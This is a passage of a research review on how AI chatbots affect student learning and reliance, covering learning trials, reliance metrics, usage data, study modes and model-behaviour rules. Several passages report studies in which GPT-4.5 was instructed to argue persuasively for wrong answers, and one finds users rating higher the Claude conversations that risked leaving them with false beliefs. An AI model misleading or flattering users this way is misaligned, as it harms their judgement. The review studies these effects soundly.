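Most of the tests so far came within minutes of practice, when cramming is hard to distinguish from learning. Contractor and Reyes retested about 210 American undergraduates after a week. In the first session, the students had 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and the researchers gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Students without AI raised their test scores from 30.6 to 56.3 per cent. Those with AI scored 7.2 points higher, an effect size of about 0.29, and the gain remained a week later. They did not rate their own knowledge any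 higher. The result is open to some doubt because students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first session's test.

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and half were to study without AI. On a surprise test after 45 days, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent right and the others 68.5 per cent, an effect size of −0.68.

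The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours against the other group's 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. Contractor and Reyes gave both of their groups the same 35 minutes, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two trials. Students may accept remembering somewhat less to save 2.6 hours, but a school that wants them to remember the material will not.

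Barcaui's trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the students took the test, and he did not check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics. He also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he gave no test at the start and assumed that both groups' forgetting curves began at 100 per cent. The trial therefore cannot establish which group forgot more, only which knew more after 45 days.

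*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compares students who used ChatGPT, Google, an e-textbook or none of these. The ChatGPT group's scores fell notably between the first test and a later one. On the first task, though, their scores fell further than the other groups' because they had started higher. The ChatGPT group still averaged 65.5 on the later test, against 59.3 for the control group and just under 68 for each of the other two groups.

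Long follow-ups are hard to run. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) randomly assigned students in a 308-student mathematics course on proofs to early or later access to an AI support system. Students could not use AI in exams. Both groups had the system after the second midterm, so only the exam before that point can be used to compare students with and without it. A tight budget ended data collection before the final exam.

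### Which models the trials used

The table gives the effect on the unassisted test where the results can be converted to an effect size. A minus sign means the group with AI did worse.

| Trial | Model | Comparison group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | GPT-4 | Notes and textbook | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | GPT-4 | Notes and textbook | −0.01 |
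| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | No AI | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5 | No AI, solution shown after an error | −0.20 |
| Barcaui, after 45 days | GPT-4 | Study without AI | −0.68 |
| Fischer and colleagues, tutor throughout | GPT-4 | Textbook only | 0.34 |
| Fischer and colleagues, reading first | GPT-4 | Textbook only | 0.13 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mainly GPT-4o | No AI | 0.29 |
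| Northcutt and colleagues | 13 models | Unrelated videos | 0.38 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models. Researchers have tested stronger models twice. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 and still found harm. This would be expected if copying causes the harm, because answers copied from a more accurate assistant are more often right. GPT Base gave a wrong answer about half the time, so a student who noticed had at least some reason to work the problem out.

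Northcutt and colleagues tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found learning gains. In their trial, more expensive models did not reliably teach better. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gain as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. One AI tutor matched the human tutors at an average of under seven cents a session, while GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21.

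## Experiments on reliance

Learning trials test what people know without the assistant. In everyday use, people still have the assistant and must decide whether to accept its answer. Researchers study that decision by having people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again.

### Measuring reliance

The participant's own first answer matters because agreement with the AI is, by itself, weak evidence of reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant's final answer matched it in nine of them, but some of those participants might have made the same mistake without ChatGPT. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out every question on which the user and the AI agree from the start, because the user may have relied on the AI or simply thought the same.

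Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also count only cases where the user and the AI disagree. When the user is wrong and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer, and failing to switch is under-reliance. When the user is right and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user keeps their own answer, and switching is over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell good advice from bad, and someone who could always do so would score 1 on both measures.

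Suppose a user and an AI separately answer the same 100 questions, and the user gets 60 right and the AI gets 80. The table compares a user who always switches to the AI's answer with one who switches on 24 of the 30 questions that only the AI got right and keeps their own answer on 7 of the 10 that only the user got right.

| Who is right at first | Questions | Right if the user always switches | Right if the user chooses when to switch |
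|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Only the user | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 81 |

The second user scores 0.8 on AI reliance and 0.7 on self-reliance, but gets only one more answer right than by always switching to the AI's answer. The maximum is 90 right answers, which would require knowing who was right in every disagreement. A user who knows only the two answers should switch every time, since the AI is right in three disagreements out of four. Doing better requires more information, such as how sure the user was. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines its benchmark as the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the user's predictions and the AI's.

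The same two scores can be good or bad depending on the AI. Suppose a better AI gets 92 questions right while the user still gets 60, including two that the AI gets wrong. Both are then right on 58, and only the AI is right on 34. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 now give about 87 right answers, five fewer than if the user always switched to the AI's answer. As AI improves, under-reliance comes to cause more wrong answers than over-reliance.

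Neither measure shows what the user learned. The user who switched answers on 24 questions might remember all 24 answers the next day or none of them, and finding out would require an unassisted test.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. With the AI's verdict alone, people switched to right advice 30 per cent of the time and kept their own answer against wrong advice 72 per cent of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these people seem to have been stubborn, with little sense of when the AI was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict,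 people switched to right advice 39 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 31 per cent, so the highlighting may have helped them a little to tell right advice from wrong. Even so, their final accuracy did not exceed their accuracy alone by more than chance could explain.

Asking people for their own answer first may change how they respond to advice, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. Few people write down their own answer before they consult an assistant.

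### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion. One design made them answer first, then showed the suggestion and let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The third hid the suggestion until they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, people either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

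The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. The AI was a simulation that misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how well participants identified that ingredient.

| | No AI (%) | Suggestion at once (%) | Had to answer, wait or click first (%) |
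|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

The three designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did far worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. The designs also failed to raise overall scores. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have under-relied on it more often when it was right, getting about five percentage points fewer of those questions correct by a rough calculation.

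The experiment is weak evidence that answering first in particular helps. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three designs together and found no significant differences among them. Each participant tried only two of nine designs, so about 45 people used each one, too few to detect a moderate difference.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked a design less the more it reduced over-reliance. The ratings only partly support this. People rated the three designs meant to reduce over-reliance as significantly more complex than those that gave suggestions at once. They rated them only slightly lower on trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and on wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), and chance could explain both gaps. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, but this could also be because trusting people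 follow more advice, whatever the design.

The benefit also differed between people. Among those who said they enjoyed hard thinking, the three designs raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent in cases where the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding the ingredient.

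Studies of language models have since tested whether it matters if the person or the AI answers first on harder tasks. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians made diagnoses with a customised GPT, some consulting it before giving their own answer and others after. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* gives the average scores: 85 per cent for clinicians who consulted the AI first, 82 per cent for those who consulted it second, and 75 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could be chance, so the trial gives no reason to think that clinicians diagnose better if they answer first.

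In the nephrology trial, clinicians with AI support included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 per cent of kidney disease cases, against 37.2 per cent for clinicians without it and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. If the advice was as accurate as GPT-5 alone, they must have passed up a right diagnosis in about a fifth of cases. Under-reliance did more harm here than over-reliance, and making clinicians commit more firmly to their own answers would not have reduced it.

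The value of starting alone may depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 Americans to play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up polluted water. Participants read seven documents, some of them untrustworthy, and wrote an essay that earned points for valid arguments, citations and judgements about sources. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none.

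When people had 10 minutes, those with early access to the chatbot wrote the best essays, averaging 3.80 points, against 3.49 for those who had it throughout and 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, by contrast, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays. People who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Those who got it only for the last 10 minutes made about as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups. The chatbot had the documents loaded and rarely if ever misreported them, so the study measures the quality of people's reasoning more than their ability to catch errors.

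Whether answering first has lasting benefits is less clear. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, draws on a study in which people checked whether claims were true. Those who judged the evidence before they saw the AI's verdict showed no detectable advantage about eight days later. Trattner treats this as an uncertain result, since failing to detect a difference does not show that two ways of working are equal. (In Trattner's paper, "answer-first" means that the AI answers first.)

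### The cost of extra effort

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people a series of writing tasks of 50 to 80 words to measure the demands such designs place on users. Each person did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one alone, and one with each of six chatbots that made them work harder. One of the six required users to draft their own response first, then commented on the draft and built on it.

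All six designs took longer than the ordinary chatbot, with which people finished in 3.15 minutes on average. They also took longer than writing without AI, so the extra steps used up the time the AI had saved. People reported a heavier workload and more frustration with every design, though drafting first raised frustration least. Drafting first also increased their sense that the writing was their own, by about one point on a five-point scale. One participant liked that the chatbot asked for an idea before it wrote anything.

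On a recall test later in the session, people scored 0.88 out of 1 for text they had written alone and 0.38 for text written with the ordinary chatbot. A chatbot that replied only with questions raised recall by 0.40, but the one that required people to write a draft first did not reliably improve it. This may be because it then wrote the finished text, whereas people using the questioning chatbot had to write their own.

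Some participants got around the rules. When a chatbot refused prompts shorter than 20 words, one person padded the request with strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Students could get around Pressey's machine too. Before the study, Chen and Gero dropped designs with long waits because a lockout seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

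In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), long waits also made users less likely to keep asking an assistant questions. Users who watched answers being written did not rate them detectably higher for taking longer, but they rated answers that appeared all at once lower than the same answers shown gradually. A company that added a delay to make people think might discourage some questions, including ones where quick help would have done no harm.

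### Finding out whether the AI was right

Users of an AI assistant have to learn how far to trust it, whereas Pressey's students had a teacher's answer key. Users could learn this by finding out after each answer whether it was right.

Research on reliance began with systems simpler than today's AI assistants. In several studies, including Lu and Yin (2021), people relied more on a system that researchers had described as more accurate. The advice in much of that research was a single recommendation or a fixed text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn an assistant's accuracy for themselves when it can also argue with them.

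American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second, and in the third they were randomly assigned to see it or not. The table gives the share of students who ended the fifth conversation with the AI's answer.

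| Experiment | Correct answer shown after each conversation | AI right in the first four (%) | AI wrong in the first four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90 | 89 |
| Third (420 students) | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Third | No | 38 | 48 |

Students who never saw the correct answers trusted an assistant that had given four wrong answers as much as one that had given four right answers. The ten-point difference in the third experiment could be chance. Students who saw the correct answers did learn to trust the unreliable assistant less. But in the first experiment, where the last question was one they had been unsure about, even they accepted its answer 61 per cent of the time.

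The third experiment used a stricter test, in which the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The AI always argued for the wrong answer, so any student who accepted it was over-relying on the AI. Seeing the correct answers cut over-reliance on the bad assistant to 21 per cent, against 48 per cent among students who did not see them. But with the good assistant, 67 per cent of those who saw the answers gave up a right answer, against 38 per cent of those who did not. Feedback taught students how accurate the assistant usually was but not how to notice its mistakes, and students who had seen that it was usually right were more easily persuaded when it was wrong.

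A typical assistant is occasionally wrong, but a short run of feedback may never reveal it. An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a two in three chance of getting four questions in a row right. After four questions, most users would have seen no errors and might trust the fifth answer more than they should.

Students were more likely to accept the AI's answer when it argued for it. In the third experiment, 42 per cent of students who had a conversation accepted the assigned answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a one-line message stating it. The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and again showed students the correct answers. Students sided with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with people 65 per cent of the time.

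Students often realised that the assistant was unreliable without knowing why. In the first experiment, one assistant had always been wrong and was following instructions to mislead students. Those who used it rated it almost as highly for being mistaken (5.7 out of 7) as for being deliberately misleading (5.9).

The experiments probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary assistant would mislead people. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as it could, and conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. But outside a laboratory, people rarely find out so quickly whether advice was right. Someone who asks about a diet or a job application may wait months for the result, which will also depend on many things other than the advice.

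### Persistence after the assistant goes

Skipped problems in the trials by Liu and colleagues suggest that even an accurate assistant can leave people less willing to try once it is taken away. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers took a skip as a sign that someone had chosen not to try.

Their third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the clearest difference. They analysed results from 168 people who had answered an easy question correctly beforehand. Everyone then worked through five reading problems from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Half had GPT-5 beside the text, and the others had a panel of general test tips. Both aids were removed before the last three problems. On those three, the GPT-5 group solved 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues counted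 any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

The gap in skipping has an effect size of 0.42, but that is only about one extra skipped problem for every five people. In the larger fractions experiment, the skip rates were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Within the GPT-5 group, people who had mainly asked for answers skipped 13 per cent of problems and those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent, though participants chose for themselves which kind of help to ask for.

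Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Once an assistant has finished a task in seconds, doing it unaided may feel slow and laborious. People who never struggle with a problem may also not discover what they are capable of. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation. They also did not vary how fast GPT-5 replied, so its complete answers might have caused the harm regardless of their speed. A trial could isolate the effect of speed by giving everyone the same answers and making one group wait for them.

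Comparing people's scores before and after an assistant is removed can also mislead. Trattner defines tool-removal cost as the difference between how well people do with and without a tool at the same point in time. A large difference may mean only that the tool was useful. To show that using it weakened people's ability, researchers have to compare their unaided work with that of people who practised in another way. Liu and colleagues made that comparison, but only minutes after the assistant was removed.

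Evidence from longer periods is mixed. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims better with AI help, but their judgement before receiving help in each session did not improve over the weeks. Their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI fell. The study had no comparison group without AI, so something else may explain the fall. Trattner also cites an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, though other changes over that time may have contributed. Karny and colleagues found that AI help improved people's results on a decision-making task while they had it, and detected no loss of skill afterwards.

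## Usage records, surveys and developers' rules

In the trials, researchers decided who got an assistant and usually how it would behave. Students working alone make those choices themselves and can ask for an answer, an explanation or a check of finished work. Developers have the fullest record of what people choose because the conversations pass through their computers.

### What people ask for

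In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published an analysis of how university students use it. *How University Students Are (Really) Using Generative AI*, by the newsletter writer jeannebealaw, reports that the company started with about a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses and kept the 574,740 about academic work. Anthropic analysed them with Clio, a tool in which Claude summarises and labels conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. Clio removes personal content and reports only overall patterns, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*.

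Anthropic sorted students' conversations with Claude by whether the student was solving a problem or producing something, such as an essay, and by whether the student wanted a quick result or worked through the task in dialogue. Each of the four combinations made up between 23 and 29 per cent of the conversations. The two quick-result groups, which Peters (2025), in *Empowering Educators*, lists as direct problem solving and direct output creation, together made up 47 per cent.

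That figure is not the share of students who copy. A conversation counts as direct if a student asks Claude to explain a theory and leaves satisfied after one reply, even though the student may have learned something. A long dialogue can also teach very little, as it did for the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who kept asking the assistant to fix their code. Still, some of the direct conversations were plainly copying. Anthropic's examples include requests for the answers to multiple-choice questions on machine learning, whereas Pressey's machine required students to press the keys themselves.

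Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, points out that the students in the sample were early adopters. He also suspects that the sample included a fair number of teachers, because some of the collaborative conversations read like lesson planning. If he is right about the teachers, students ask for quick results more often than the report suggests. For example, if teachers held a fifth of the collaborative conversations and none of the direct ones, leaving them out would raise the direct share from 47 to about 53 per cent.

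OpenAI's comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), covers users in general, not just students. Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts. About 10 per cent of the messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Sorted by purpose, 49 per cent sought information or advice, 40 per cent asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 per cent did neither. The study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, so the figures provide little evidence about schools. Asking for the answer to a homework question and asking for an explanation of the idea behind it could both count as seeking information.

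Neither company had a category for students who offer an answer and ask whether it is right, which is the request closest to Pressey's procedure. The nearest figure is from OpenAI, which found that about two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text that the user supplied. But a student who gets back a corrected paragraph receives the answer along with the feedback, and may accept it without looking at what changed.

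Both companies also counted conversations or messages, not people. If one of ten students had Claude answer thirty homework questions in separate conversations, and the other nine each asked for one explanation, 30 of the 39 conversations, or 77 per cent, would be requests for answers, although nine of the ten students never made such a request. Counting conversations can also understate copying, because a student who copies everything in one long conversation counts only once.

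Teachers use AI assistants for marking, the job Pressey most wanted to take off their hands. Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations that university educators had with Claude in May and June 2025. About 7 per cent concerned assessing students, and in nearly half of the grading conversations the educator handed over most of the task. Axios' *Educators are turning to AI, even for grading* (2025) reports that many teachers think nobody should outsource grading. Unlike Pressey's machine, a chatbot marking an essay has no teacher's answer key, so a student may get instant feedback that is wrong.

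### What students report

Surveys count people instead of conversations, and they include students who use other companies' assistants or none. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, asked 1,041 full-time undergraduates about AI for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. Ninety-two per cent used it in some form, up from 66 per cent a year earlier, and 88 per cent had used it for assessed work, up from 53 per cent. Explaining concepts was the most common use. Eighteen per cent said they had put AI-written text directly into their work. About half said they used AI to save time, and about half said it improved the quality of their work.

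AI use was less common among younger students at that point. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,391 American teenagers in the autumn of 2024, and 26 per cent said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share a year earlier. Fifty-four per cent thought it acceptable to use ChatGPT to research new topics, 29 per cent to solve mathematics problems and 18 per cent to write essays.

In the surveys, explanation is the most common use of AI and a minority of students seem to copy its output outright, while Anthropic's records suggest that in nearly half of conversations the user wants a quick result. Both can be true, because the British survey asked whether a student had ever used AI in a given way. Someone who asked for one explanation in October and forty answers in May would tick both boxes. Students also have reasons to under-report what their university forbids. Even the paid participants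 in Shen and Tamkin's pilot often broke a rule against using AI, and students have more to lose by admitting it.

### Study modes

The companies responded with settings that hold back the answer. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025. The company said the mode aimed to put conceptual understanding ahead of what its *Navigating AI in education together* calls "convenient shortcuts". Claude asks students how they would approach a problem before it helps. Later that year Anthropic opened the mode to everyone and added a version to its programming tool, Claude Code. That version leaves marked gaps in a program for the user to fill. It comes closest to an answer-first design, because the user has to produce something before the work can go on.

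OpenAI followed on 29 July with study mode in ChatGPT. Leah Belsky, who runs its education business, told *Education Week* that "learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025, *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature*). The mode adds friction with questions, hints and prompts to reflect, and breaks explanations into short sections. It uses the student's replies and earlier chats to set its level, and gives quizzes with comments on the answers. In August Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini assistant, which likewise takes students through a problem with questions, diagrams and quizzes.

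OpenAI built study mode by giving its model instructions written with teachers and learning researchers. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says this approach causes some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations, and that the company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Unlike the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial, study mode has no list of correct solutions and must work out the answer to whatever the student brings, so it is more likely to give a wrong hint.

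A larger difference is that a student who tires of study mode's questions can turn it off in the middle of a conversation and ask again. *OpenAI Launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*, on the trade site Maginative, had said that the feature would not let students off the hook until they understood the material. The Turkish students had no such option, and the chess players who could ask for help at any time did so more and more often. A voluntary mode could still help people who want to learn and find it hard to resist asking for answers, but it will do much less for students who just want to finish their homework.

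By 2026 study mode was available on every ChatGPT plan and with every model, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. Availability is a poor measure of use, and more useful figures would be how many students turn the mode on more than once, how long they stay in it, and how often they leave it just before an answer. OpenAI's launch announcement included none of these figures and no test scores. In it, OpenAI quoted college students who had tried the mode, one of whom felt confident about a difficult topic after a three-hour session. The company also promised longer-term studies and named researchers at Stanford University as partners.

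Even good usage figures would not show that the mode helps students learn. Keen students are more likely to turn it on and, like Jensen's laboratory students, would probably have done well anyway. Measuring the mode's own effect would require assigning it at random, or at least offering it to some classes and not others.

### Published rules on reliance

An assistant's ordinary behaviour matters more than its study mode, because most people use the assistant outside that mode. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents now address whether people should rely on the model.

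In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training Claude, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to encourage reliance on itself when this is not in a person's genuine interest. They define acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence would not be in their interest.

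OpenAI used the same example in its *Model Spec* (2025), asking whether a request for code should get a detailed explanation or just code that runs. It treated such matters as guidelines, the weakest level of instruction, which a user can override without saying so outright. OpenAI wanted as many rules as possible at this level so that the model would not be paternalistic.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the user's. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond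 to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again, and to raise these points without treating its prediction as the person's decision.

For homework, these rules mostly favour answering. A student who pastes in a question and writes nothing else has not asked to be taught, and an adult with the same question may only need the result. Claude could infer from the form of the question that it is coursework, but a worksheet looks much the same whether a pupil, a parent or a teacher pastes it in. Insisting on hints would annoy the parent and the teacher, while always answering would give the pupil the same kind of help that GPT Base gave the Turkish students.

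Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do when the choice is hard. A pupil who wants the answer tonight and also wants to pass an exam in June is a hard case, since both wishes are real. The rules also describe how developers intend their models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

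### Felt and measured learning

Students often cannot tell how relying on AI affects their learning, although Anthropic's test of what people would endorse on reflection depends on their being able to. Those who practised with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and the AI group in Contractor and Reyes's trial did not notice that they had learned more.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019) compared the two kinds of learning directly in a Harvard experiment without AI. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, including Gregory Kestin of the later tutoring trial, randomly divided about 150 students in an introductory physics course into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture by an experienced instructor while the other worked on the same problems in small teams before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups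 swapped for the second class. Both groups got the same handouts and content, so the main difference was whether students tried the problems before seeing how to solve them.

After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a test. Those who had tried the problems first scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook struggling with a problem for a sign of poor learning, and the smoothness of the lecture for a sign of good learning. The students took the tests straight after each class, so the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasted.

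An assistant's clear, instant answer resembles a polished lecture. A company that tuned a study mode by asking students how much they had learned could therefore make it worse, by removing the effort that students dislike. Ratings can mislead in other uses too. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues used privacy-preserving software to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the user might come away with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions not really their own. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. The researchers measured risk, not harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who do not.

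Angell's chemistry students and the Syracuse freshmen also enjoyed the punchboard, and they did better on examinations. They still had to choose the answers themselves, whereas students may enjoy chatbots most for removing that work.

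## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Two critics of AI in schools relate chatbots to the old teaching machines in different but compatible ways. jdweber, in *The Machine That Thinks for Students*, calls a chatbot the "exact inversion" of Skinner's design, because Skinner's machine could not go on until the student responded, whereas a chatbot responds in the student's place. Audrey Watters, in *Spot the Difference*, sees one continuous tradition. Writing a century after Pressey's 1926 article, she argues that the digital tools that came after his machine "have never really broken from this legacy", which she associates with behaviourism, eugenics and control. jdweber compares what each device requires of students, while Watters is concerned with who decides what they learn and how.

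In *Broken Record*, a column on the National Education Policy Center's website, Watters complains that companies keep renaming one idea, from intelligent tutoring systems to adaptive learning, then personalised learning and now AI tutors. That history is a good reason to distrust the next forecast of a revolution. It is weaker evidence about whether a device helps students learn, since Pressey's machine failed commercially even though nearly all the early classroom comparisons favoured self-scoring devices. *The Quest for an “Automatic Teacher”*, Education Next's review of her book, likewise judges that her histories fail to cast doubt on personalised learning.

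Defenders of AI tutoring reply that a machine that can converse is a different kind of machine. Trumbore (2023), in *ChatGPT could be an effective and affordable tutor*, recalls that in 1966 the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted that computers would one day give millions of schoolchildren a personal tutor, as Alexander the Great had Aristotle. In *AI Tutors*, their published debate (Bailey and Warner, 2024), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that books and the internet gave people information they still had to interpret, whereas AI gives them expertise on demand. John Warner thinks the excitement means nothing. The trials in which AI tutors roughly matched human ones support Bailey on what the technology can do, and Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* draws a similar conclusion from four recent randomised trials.

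According to Eedi's *AI in Education #4*, the British education researcher Carl Hendrick regards earlier educational technology as a history of expensive failure, because its designers did not understand how people learn. He expects AI systems to do better by tracking each student's hesitations and errors over weeks and timing practice to match. But the system he describes is closer to Pressey's drill machine of 1927, which dropped a question after two right answers in a row, than to ChatGPT. He is working with Alpha School, an American private school that bans chatbots and has students answer carefully designed questions. The school has not published its data on outcomes.

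A designer can build a conversational tutor that requires the student to attempt an answer, or one that gives the answer, so the ability to converse doesn't determine whether a device teaches.

### What carries over

The rule that students should commit to an answer before seeing the right one is about how people learn, so it should apply to any device. Students learned less genetics when a lesson showed them the answer first, and Turkish pupils did worse after practising with a chatbot that gave answers on request. There is less evidence that the rule improves decisions made with the assistant still at hand. Doctors who gave their own diagnosis before consulting an AI did no better than those who consulted it first, so schools have more reason than hospitals to adopt the rule.

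Students can avoid thinking about the questions with either tool, but this is harder to detect with a chatbot. Pressey's machine counted key presses, so a student who pressed keys without reading the questions ended up with a high count, which the teacher would take as a sign of ignorance. A student who pastes a worksheet into a chatbot hands in mostly correct answers, which the teacher may take as a sign of knowledge. Homework marks are therefore much weaker evidence of learning than Pressey's counter was.

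For the same reason, the unassisted test matters more now than it did in 1930. The early experimenters could run one with almost no extra effort, because nobody could carry the machine into the final examination. Researchers who study AI have to arrange the test and make sure nobody uses AI during it.

### Who asks the questions

Pressey's machine presented every question on the sheet, so students got feedback on all of them. Users of an AI assistant have to think of the questions themselves, and many don't bother. *Scientists Gave 12-Year-Olds Access to an AI Tutor* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a two-year study in which pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools were offered an AI tutor called Khanmigo and largely ignored it.

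Sal Khan, founder of the American online-lesson provider Khan Academy, predicted in 2023 that AI would bring perhaps the largest positive change education had ever seen. Three years later he told the news site Chalkbeat that for many students it had been "a non-event", as Watters (2026) recounts in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*. Khan Academy has since built its AI tutor, Khanmigo, into its exercises, so that students can get advice while they work on a particular problem. Watters thinks the organisation is forcing on students a product they had declined. The change also brings Khanmigo nearer to Pressey's arrangement, in which the question came first and the device responded to the student's work on it.

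Khan Academy's chief learning officer suggested that students had not asked the right kinds of questions. Watters replies that no research shows that better questions lead to better learning. Shen and Tamkin's experiment provides some weak evidence that they do, since programmers who asked about concepts scored higher than those who had the assistant write their code.

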